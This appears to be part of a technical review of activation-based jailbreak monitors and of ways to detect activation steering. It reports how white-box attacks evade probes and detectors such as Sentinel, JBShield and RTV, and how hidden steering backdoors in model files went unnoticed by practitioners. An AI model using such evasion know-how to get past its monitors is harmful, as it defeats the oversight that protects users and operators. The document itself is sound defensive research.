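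The Sentinel monitor keeps accurate layers whose blind spots differ. It lists each layer's probe scores, one for each type of rewording, and drops a layer if its list has a high cosine similarity to that of a layer already chosen. With two types of rewording, for example, layers with scores (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1) have a similarity above 0.99, so the second adds little. Layers with scores (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.22, so Sentinel would keep both. On Qwen3-8B, it keeps 8 of 36 layers, joins their activations into one vector and trains a single classifier on that vector.

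An attacker with full knowledge of the monitor got past a one-layer version every time and a version using several layers at most 58% of the time. Liu and colleagues write that Sentinel maintains over 94% detection accuracy under this kind of attack. That is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure, since a monitor that misses 58% of attacks catches only 42%. The 58% seems to count every prompt that got past the monitor, whether or not the model then gave a harmful answer, so the share of attacks that both evaded the monitor and produced a harmful answer could be lower.

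Another attack, which had an additional constraint, never succeeded. But the constraint made the attacker's task harder, so this failure is weak evidence of what an attacker could do without it.

Sentinel's results on ordinary prompts also warrant caution. Its harmful training examples were 1,000 sexual or otherwise explicit prompts, and its harmless ones described scenes in a home. On a collection of 5,000 jailbreaks, Sentinel was 91% accurate, compared with 72% for JBShield, another activation-based detector. But the collection apparently contains no harmless prompts, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

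### Rebuilding JBShield

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) starts with the JBShield detector, which raises an alarm only if a request's harm signal and jailbreak signal, each read at a single layer, both reach their thresholds. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that targeted JBShield got past it and drew harmful answers about half the time.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely activations align with the refusal direction in 15 places, at three layers for each of the prompt's last five tokens:

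F_l,p = cos(r_l, h_l,p)

Here r_l is the refusal direction at layer l and h_l,p is the activation at token position p. RTV then calculates how far these 15 numbers lie from their averages for harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones, using the covariance-adjusted distance described earlier. The smaller distance is the score:

score = min(distance from harmless group, distance from harmful group)

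RTV therefore flags requests that resemble neither group. In the test, harmless and plain harmful prompts both had a median score of 2.7, while the attacks that had defeated JBShield had a median of 7.1. RTV caught all 164 of those attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 133 (81%) at 1%. The 1% false-alarm rate is imprecise because it represents only two false alarms among the test's 200 other prompts.

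On the more familiar attacks, JBShield was often better:

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 91% | 96% |
| Generated string (GCG) | 98% | 88% |
| Automatically evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 97% | 72% |
| Rewriting by a language model (PAIR) | 77% | 58% |
| Average of nine ordinary attacks | 95% | 90% |
| Attack targeting JBShield | about 0% | 100% |

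Part of JBShield's lead over RTV on ordinary attacks comes from its setup, which uses examples of each kind of attack, while RTV needs none. Even so, an operator who looked only at those attacks would have kept JBShield, the weaker system.

The perfect detection in the last row is weaker evidence for RTV than it seems, because Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying how those same prompts differed from others. Their attack on RTV is a better test. With full knowledge of the monitor and about 13 times the computation, the attacker got an undetected harmful answer to 7 of 100 requests. For a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%.

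Derya and Sunar explain this resistance as a conflict between the attacker's aims of weakening refusal and making the request look harmless to RTV. These aims may not conflict, because the model does not normally refuse harmless prompts, so moving a request towards the harmless group should weaken refusal too. The difficulty is more likely to be controlling 15 readings at once. In the attacks on JBShield, the refusal reading lay between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 18 but had drifted back towards the harmful group by layer 32.

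RTV deliberately treats plain harmful requests as normal and relies on the model to refuse them. This weakness matters more for steering than for prompts, because if someone has steered the model so that it no longer refuses, neither RTV nor the model would stop those requests. Removing the refusal direction at every layer would also set all 15 readings to zero for every request, so they could no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Derya and Sunar tested only prompts, on one model.

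### Training the model to keep harm readable

All these designs change only the monitor. Obfuscated adversarial training, proposed by Bailey and colleagues, changes the model instead. The developer first trains a probe to detect harm and then freezes it. While training the model, the developer repeatedly searches for altered inputs that the probe misses, and adjusts the model's weights so that the probe detects them again. If this works, the harm signal stays where the probe can detect it.

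A September 2026 analysis examined two Llama 3.2 models trained in this way, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. It ran three attacks on each of 20 harmful prompts, for 60 cases per model. The attacker could change the vectors that represent the prompt's words, which is more access than an ordinary user has. The thresholds allowed a 1% false alarm rate on a set of harmless prompts.

| Attack | Caught, 1B model | Caught, 3B model |
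|---|---|---|
| Ignores the probes | 100% | 100% |
| Targets the probes, smallest budget | 22% | 62% |
| Second budget | 2% | 35% |
| Third budget | 0% | 13% |
| Largest budget | 0% | 0% |

At the largest budget, the probes caught none of the 60 cases on either model, and an automated judge gave the answers an average harm score of about 0.81 out of 1. The cases came from only 20 prompts, so this result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%.

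Evading the probes made the attacks less harmful when the attack budget was small. On the 1B model, answers from attacks that targeted the probes scored 0.68 for harm at the smallest budget, compared with 0.82 for attacks that ignored them. At the largest budget, the scores were 0.81 and 0.85. A test with a small attack budget could therefore make this kind of training look much more protective than it is.

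The training caused some of the added weights to write a signal that the probes could read. Removing the part of these weights that was aligned with the probes lowered detection further on the 1B model at the smallest budget, by 11 percentage points more than an equally large random change did. In the 3B model, the strongest attack reduced the signal from these weights by about two-thirds. In the 1B model, the signal persisted, but larger changes elsewhere in the activations outweighed it.

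The analysis covers only one training seed per model size and has no matching models without the training. It therefore cannot show how much protection the training added, or whether the 3B model resisted longer because of its size.

### Linking harmfulness to refusal

Chua and colleagues developed a training method, HARC, that also changes the model, but it is meant to make the model refuse. They had found jailbreaks that suppressed the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or both. HARC trains the model to produce both signals whenever a request or reply is harmful.

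For a request, Chua and colleagues measure p_harm, the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the last instruction token, and p_ref, the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the last template token. Each harmful prompt then adds this penalty to the training loss:

harmful: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the level that both signals should reach. For a harmless prompt, the penalty applies to any positive signal:

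harmless: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

If m is 0.5, a harmful request with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a penalty of 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. A second pair of penalties applies the same rule to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The full objective is

loss = a × request penalty + b × reply penalty + c × change on harmless prompts + d × refusal error

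The third term penalises changes to the probabilities the model gives to words on harmless prompts. The fourth trains the model to refuse harmful prompts. The weights a to d set the importance of each term.

Under the threat model, attackers can send prompts, including over several turns, but cannot change the model. Chua and colleagues tested four such attacks. The table compares HARC with ordinary training on the same data and with RepBend, another method that reshapes activations.

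| Model and training | Average attack success | CodeAttack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Same data, ordinary training | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 29.5% | 87.8% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Same data, ordinary training | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| RepBend | 1.9% | 2.5% | 100% |
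| HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

The comparison with ordinary training is the most informative, because both methods used the same examples. HARC cut attack success more than ordinary training did, and the models refused far fewer harmless prompts. RepBend had the lowest average attack success, but it made the models refuse almost all the harmless prompts in this set.

CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to defend against, because its harmfulness signal before the reply was weak and HARC had little to strengthen. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, HARC did lower CodeAttack's success rate from 69% to 24%, and the success rates of the other three attacks fell below 1%.

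Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who knew about it. They found that someone with access to the weights could undo it by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples, so HARC offers little protection once the weights are public.

HARC could make an activation monitor more or less effective. After training, DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the region of ordinary harmful prompts, which should make them easier to detect with a monitor that reads the request. But HARC also made the harmfulness and refusal directions more similar in the layers it trained and later ones. By the earlier calculation, if their cosine rose from 0.3 to 0.8, removing the refusal direction would reduce a harmfulness probe's gap from 10 to 3.6, instead of to 9.1. A model that is safer against prompts might therefore be harder to monitor under steering, though Chua and colleagues did not measure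 this.

### Reading compared with steering

An operator who can read a harm signal could also use it to steer the model back towards refusal. A July 2026 study compared monitoring with steering on Qwen2.5-1.5B under a prefill attack, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. The monitor caught all the attacked harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Strengthening the harm signal through steering restored 71% to 83% of refusals, but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless requests.

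At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, steering would restore seven or eight refusals but also refuse about 400 to 500 harmless requests. A fixed steering vector pushes the model towards refusing every request, whereas a monitor affects only those that reach its threshold.

The prefill attack is also an easy test for a monitor that reads the request. These models process text in order, so words added to the reply cannot change the request's activations. A perfect score against this attack is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would perform against attacks that rewrite the request.

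Steering does not have to treat every request alike. AlphaSteer, a method published in 2025, makes the size of the push depend on the activation:

h' = h + λΔh, where Δ = MP

The matrix P keeps only the part of an activation h that lies in the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions in which harmless activations have no component. Ph is therefore 0 for harmless requests. For harmful requests, a learned matrix M turns Ph into a push towards refusal, r, so MPh ≈ r. The constant λ sets the strength of this push.

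This cannot work in the toy model, because harmless A and B already point in both of its dimensions. In a model with three numbers per activation, where the third is always zero for harmless requests, P would keep only the third number. If a harmful request at (3, 1, 5) gets the full push, a request whose third number is 1 gets a fifth of it, and a harmless one at (2, 0, 0) does not move. In a real model, harmless activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so P has to keep the directions in which they vary least.

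Selective steering should therefore cause fewer needless refusals, but it relies on the same kind of signal as a monitor. If an attacker brings the third number to zero, the push disappears, and a probe reading that number would also miss the request. Selective steering also doesn't alert the operator unless it is paired with a separate monitor.

CAST, another selective method, had less encouraging results. It adds a refusal vector only when the activations meet a condition. In the tests by Chua and colleagues, it lowered average attack success on Llama-3.1-8B only from 43.0% to 35.5%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.9% to 28.3%. Accuracy on a set of school-level maths problems fell from 74% to 58%, so CAST probably steered many ordinary requests too. Both the benefit and the harm were smaller on Qwen2.5-7B.

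### When a second detector helps

Adding a text classifier to an activation monitor helps only if the classifier catches attacks that the monitor misses. Suppose the activation monitor misses 20 of 100 attacks, the text classifier misses 30, and the system raises an alarm if either one does. The system then misses only the attacks that both miss, which could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

| How the failures overlap | Attacks both miss | Attacks caught |
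|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% × 30% = 6% | 94% |
| Fully correlated | 20% | 80% |

In the second case, the text classifier misses every attack that the activation monitor misses, plus ten more, so adding it catches no new attacks but can still add false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of harmless requests and these errors are independent, the pair flags about 2%. An operator needs to know what share of the monitor's misses the text classifier catches, which is 70% in the first case and zero in the second.

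Requiring both detectors to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but makes the pair easier to defeat. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, MTK caught 95% of ordinary attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. SelfDefend, which has a separate language model judge the prompt, caught 99% of the attacks but flagged 55% of those harmless prompts. If either detector could raise the alarm, at least 55% of the harmless prompts would be flagged. If both had to agree, at most 2% would be, and the pair would still catch at least 94% of the attacks. But an attacker would then have to defeat only one of the two, which is the same weakness JBShield had.

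Detectors that fail independently also give less protection against an attacker who can keep trying than against one who gets a single attempt. In the example with correlated failures, an attacker has a 95% chance of getting at least one attack past both detectors after 14 unrelated attempts. With independent failures, the attacker needs 49 attempts for the same chance. The second detector makes the attacker try more times and gives the operator more alarms to act on before an attack gets through.

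An activation monitor and a text classifier should fail differently under steering. If the classifier runs on a separate, unsteered model, steering the monitored model doesn't change the score it gives the request. If it also checks replies, a successful attack has to produce the harmful text it is meant to detect. It may still miss softly worded requests, as in Karne's tests.

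## Whether steering itself can be detected

When a borrowed plugin makes a model promote a brand of shoes, a harmfulness monitor has no harmful content to flag. To catch this manipulation, an operator needs evidence that someone has altered the activations, whatever the text is about. The operator can look for that evidence by using an outside program to compare the activations with normal ones, or by asking the model whether its activations have been altered.

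### How far steering moves an activation

Steering adds αv to an activation. How visible this is depends on how much ordinary activations already vary along v. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, express it as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance of activations without steering. If we consider one direction on its own, the ratio is the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation. Suppose steering adds 5, ordinary activations follow a normal distribution, and the detector's threshold allows 1% false alarms:

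| Natural standard deviation along v | Shift in standard deviations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 37% |
| 1.25 | 4 | 95% |

A steered activation doesn't necessarily stand out, even though Mishra, Khashabi and Liu proved that almost surely no prompt produces it. In the first row of the table, steering moves an activation from 4 to 9 along v. If prompts could produce only even numbers along v, no prompt could produce 9, but it would lie between 8 and 10, which prompts would produce often. To recognise 9 as impossible, the detector would need a list of every activation that prompts can reach, and there are far too many prompts to compile one.

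The detection rates in the table also assume that the detector knows v. An operator who doesn't know v could use the covariance-adjusted distance from the average, which covers all directions at once. Derya and Sunar describe this distance as a mature tool for spotting unusual inputs, and cite a benchmark where it was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of model failure. But it is much worse at detecting subtle steering than a detector that knows v. With 2,304 independent, normally distributed numbers per activation, the squared distance averages 2,304 on ordinary requests, with a standard deviation of about 68. A shift of 4 standard deviations along v adds only 16 to the squared distance, so the detection rate at 1% false alarms falls from 95% to about 2%. Getting back to 95% would take a shift of about 17 standard deviations.

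Averaging over more tokens makes steering easier to detect if the steering applies to all of them. If tokens varied independently, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations in each of 100 tokens would be a shift of 5 standard deviations in their average. The real gain is smaller because tokens in one conversation share a topic and style, so the averages also vary between conversations.

Removing a direction may be easier to notice than adding one, because every activation then has a component of exactly zero along it, and hundreds of zeros in a row are conspicuous. Removal would make Derya and Sunar's RTV monitor useless for picking out harmful requests, but the monitor might still reveal that something had changed. If 15 zeros are far from both of its reference groups, it would raise an alarm on all traffic. Nobody appears to have tested this.

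### Scrubbing activations at runtime

Yan and colleagues, who built the brand-promoting plugins, also propose a defence called Scrubbing. It runs while the model writes, suppresses abnormal-looking changes to activations, and "orthogonalises" the path activations take between layers. The second step presumably removes the component a plugin added, but the paper gives no formula. Scrubbing needs no retraining and no list of known bad plugins.

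Yan and colleagues report that Scrubbing reduced attack success by 80% in the configuration they evaluated. They publish no table of results for it and don't name the models or brands, so the figure is hard to interpret. For example, one plugin made Llama 3.1 8B mention Coca-Cola in 97.8% of answers. An 80% reduction would leave about 20%, which is less than the 26.7% of answers in which the unmodified model mentioned the brand. If the figure applies to cases like this, Scrubbing either removed the manipulation completely or also suppressed some ordinary mentions.

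They also don't report whether the plugin's advertised function, stronger refusal of harmful requests, still worked. The user installed the plugin to steer the model, so a defence that removes all steering would be safe but would make the plugin pointless. We also can't tell from an abnormal activation whether the person who caused it meant harm.

According to Yan and colleagues, existing detectors could hardly identify the tampering. They name checks on the model's weights, text filters and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is. These methods would plausibly fail, because steering leaves the weights unchanged and the output is fluent shopping advice, but the paper gives no detection rate for any of them. Its audit of eight steering tools found that none monitored activations for abnormal changes, which doesn't show that such monitoring would fail to detect steering.

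### Training a model to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether someone had injected a vector into their activations and which concept it represented. To make a vector for each of 500 concepts, they took the activation for a prompt about the concept and subtracted the average activation for neutral household words. They added each vector at the prompt's last token, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

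In half of the detection examples, the model had to name the injected concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested the wrong concept. The rest contained either a random vector of the same length or no vector, and the correct answer was that no concept had been injected. The researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instruction data to preserve the models' other abilities.

The table gives the results for 121 concepts that were not in the training data. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which a vector pushed the model towards a wrong answer to a factual question.

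| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Concept named after | Steered to wrong answer before | Steered to wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
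| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Detection rose sharply with injection strength, as the signal-to-noise formula predicts. Gemma 2 9B detected none of the injections at half the vector's natural length, 56% at full length and 94% at double length.

No model raised a false alarm in the main test, but that test had only 125 clean trials, so the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%. In another test, which varied the token where the injection took place, Gemma raised false alarms in 4% to 6% of clean trials.

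The training did not produce a general alarm for tampering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made new vectors by other methods, gave them the same length as the training vectors, and compared their directions:

| Cosine with the training method's vector | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 89% to 96% |
| 0.70 | 64% |
| 0.24 to 0.29 | 1% to 9% |
| 0.00 (random) | 0% |

The result in the last row arises partly because training taught the models to ignore random vectors. An operator who wants to catch any alteration would have to train on different examples, which might cause more false alarms.

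A model that detects steering does not necessarily resist it. All five models that took the factual test gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training. Part of the increase arose because strong steering made the original models write nonsense, which didn't count. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and were steered more successfully.

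Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests before the training and 23% after. With a vector that encouraged compliance, the trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength tested. Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute the increase partly to the fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless. Other abilities also declined, with Gemma's accuracy on school-level maths falling from 83% to 13%. Applying the learned weight changes at 70% of full strength brought accuracy back to 67%, but detection fell to 77%.

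### Reports from models without this training

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they noticed any. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and named the concept before writing anything that could have revealed it. The two best Claude models succeeded in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

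A model might report an injection without detecting one, if steering makes it more inclined to say yes. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but that some evidence of detection survived the controls. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested for this bias directly. Gemma 3 27B detected and named 34.7% of injected concepts, with false alarms in 0.3% of 972 clean trials, and injections didn't make models more likely to agree with unrelated false statements. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoided yes-or-no questions by asking three smaller models which of ten positions held the injection. All three did better than the 10% expected from guessing.

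*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B arrives at its answer. Some of the model's features, which the paper calls gates, promote the answer "No" by default. An injected vector activates many weaker features soon after the layer where it enters, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the most important gates to their unsteered values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

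This mechanism seems to come from preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Before any chat training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has published checkpoints from each training stage, the false alarms disappeared only after preference training.

Removing the refusal direction at a moderate strength raised Gemma's detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Detection probably rose because safety training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. So an attacker who removes refusal wouldn't necessarily stop the model from reporting injections. A single trained vector, added permanently, worked better, raising detection of unfamiliar concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms.

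Detection can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Qwen-32B accurate information about how a model might detect an injection raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. The model was less reliable at identifying the injected concept. It nearly always recognised "programming" and "truth", but often gave those answers when the researchers had injected something else.

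These experiments mostly injected the concept of an ordinary word and then asked the model about it. None of the results above shows that a model would notice the loss of its own refusal direction, or report it while writing a harmful reply. The steered model also produces any such report, so whoever controls the steering may be able to change the answer.

### Recovering in the middle of a reply

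A model may react to steering without being prompted to do so. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. When asked how to calculate probabilities, Llama-3.3-70B began to discuss body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability while the steering was still on.

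Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved it in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved theirs in under 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. Telling the models to stop if they noticed themselves going off-topic raised the 70B model's restart rate to 31.7% and its improvement rate to 14.8%.

The model may restart because it detects a disturbance in its activations, or only because it reads its own off-topic text and corrects it. To find out, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, while the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The text already written is therefore enough to trigger a restart,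 and steering interferes with the correction.

Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain by text alone. The researchers took 447 successful recoveries and scored replies written under the same steering:

| Text before the scored part | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text raised the score by 21.8 points and the model's own correction raised it by 45.8, so recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the recovery. The rest might come from an internal response to the steering, or from a correction being more useful context than a generic passage. Selection probably also contributes, since the 447 cases were chosen because the model had recovered, while the other two rows had no such filter.

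McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues did not steer towards harmful content. There is reason to expect less resistance to such steering, because a model steered to comply with a harmful request writes an answer that doesn't look off-topic.

### What a check on the software can settle

A check that reruns the same request on a trusted copy of the model doesn't have to allow for the variety of ordinary requests, as a statistical detector does. In the earlier example, the trusted copy would give 4 and the steered model 9. That difference is only half the natural standard deviation of 10, but it is 500 times the rounding difference between two computers, if that is perhaps 0.01.

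Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check of this kind for customers who don't trust the company running a model. Exact repetition rarely works, because computers add numbers in different orders and round them differently. In one experiment they cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different replies, even though the model always took its most probable token. DiFR therefore gives the company and the checker the same random seed and measures, for each token t that the company returned,

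difference = score of the checker's preferred token − score of t

Each score includes the random number from the shared seed. The difference is zero when the two agree, which happened for over 98% of tokens. The checker averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on different hardware. After 300 tokens, this test distinguished a model with heavily rounded weights from the original with an AUROC above 0.999. A version that compares compressed activations needed two tokens.

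Karvonen and colleagues tested rounding, wrong sampling settings and simulated bugs, but not steering. Steering strong enough to change a reply should be detectable, because it changes the model's token probabilities. The checker would detect a plugin that acts only on shopping questions only by rerunning some of those questions. The checker also needs the model's weights, so most customers of a closed model couldn't run the check.

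*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also describes a further limit of comparing activations. A match proves that the approved model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Checking the choice of tokens closes much of that gap. A mathematical proof of the whole computation would also close it, but took about 44 minutes per token in one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite.

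Special hardware offers another way to check for steering. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes processors with a protected area that can prove to a customer which program is running inside it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses such an area to recompute parts of a closed model's work and compare them with the company's records. If the proof covers the program, the weights and every file the program loads, it can establish that nobody added an unapproved vector, however small. No statistical test can establish this, because some shifts are always too small for it to detect.

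Such a proof depends on the operator approving the right software, so a poisoned vector like those Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested will pass if the operator has approved it. Reading the code may not help much either. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 machine-learning practitioners spent 15 minutes comparing clean model files with versions in which hidden steering code made up 1% to 1.5% of each file. None raised a security concern before the researchers warned them, and a majority preferred the altered version of each model, by 8 to 6 and 10 to 4.
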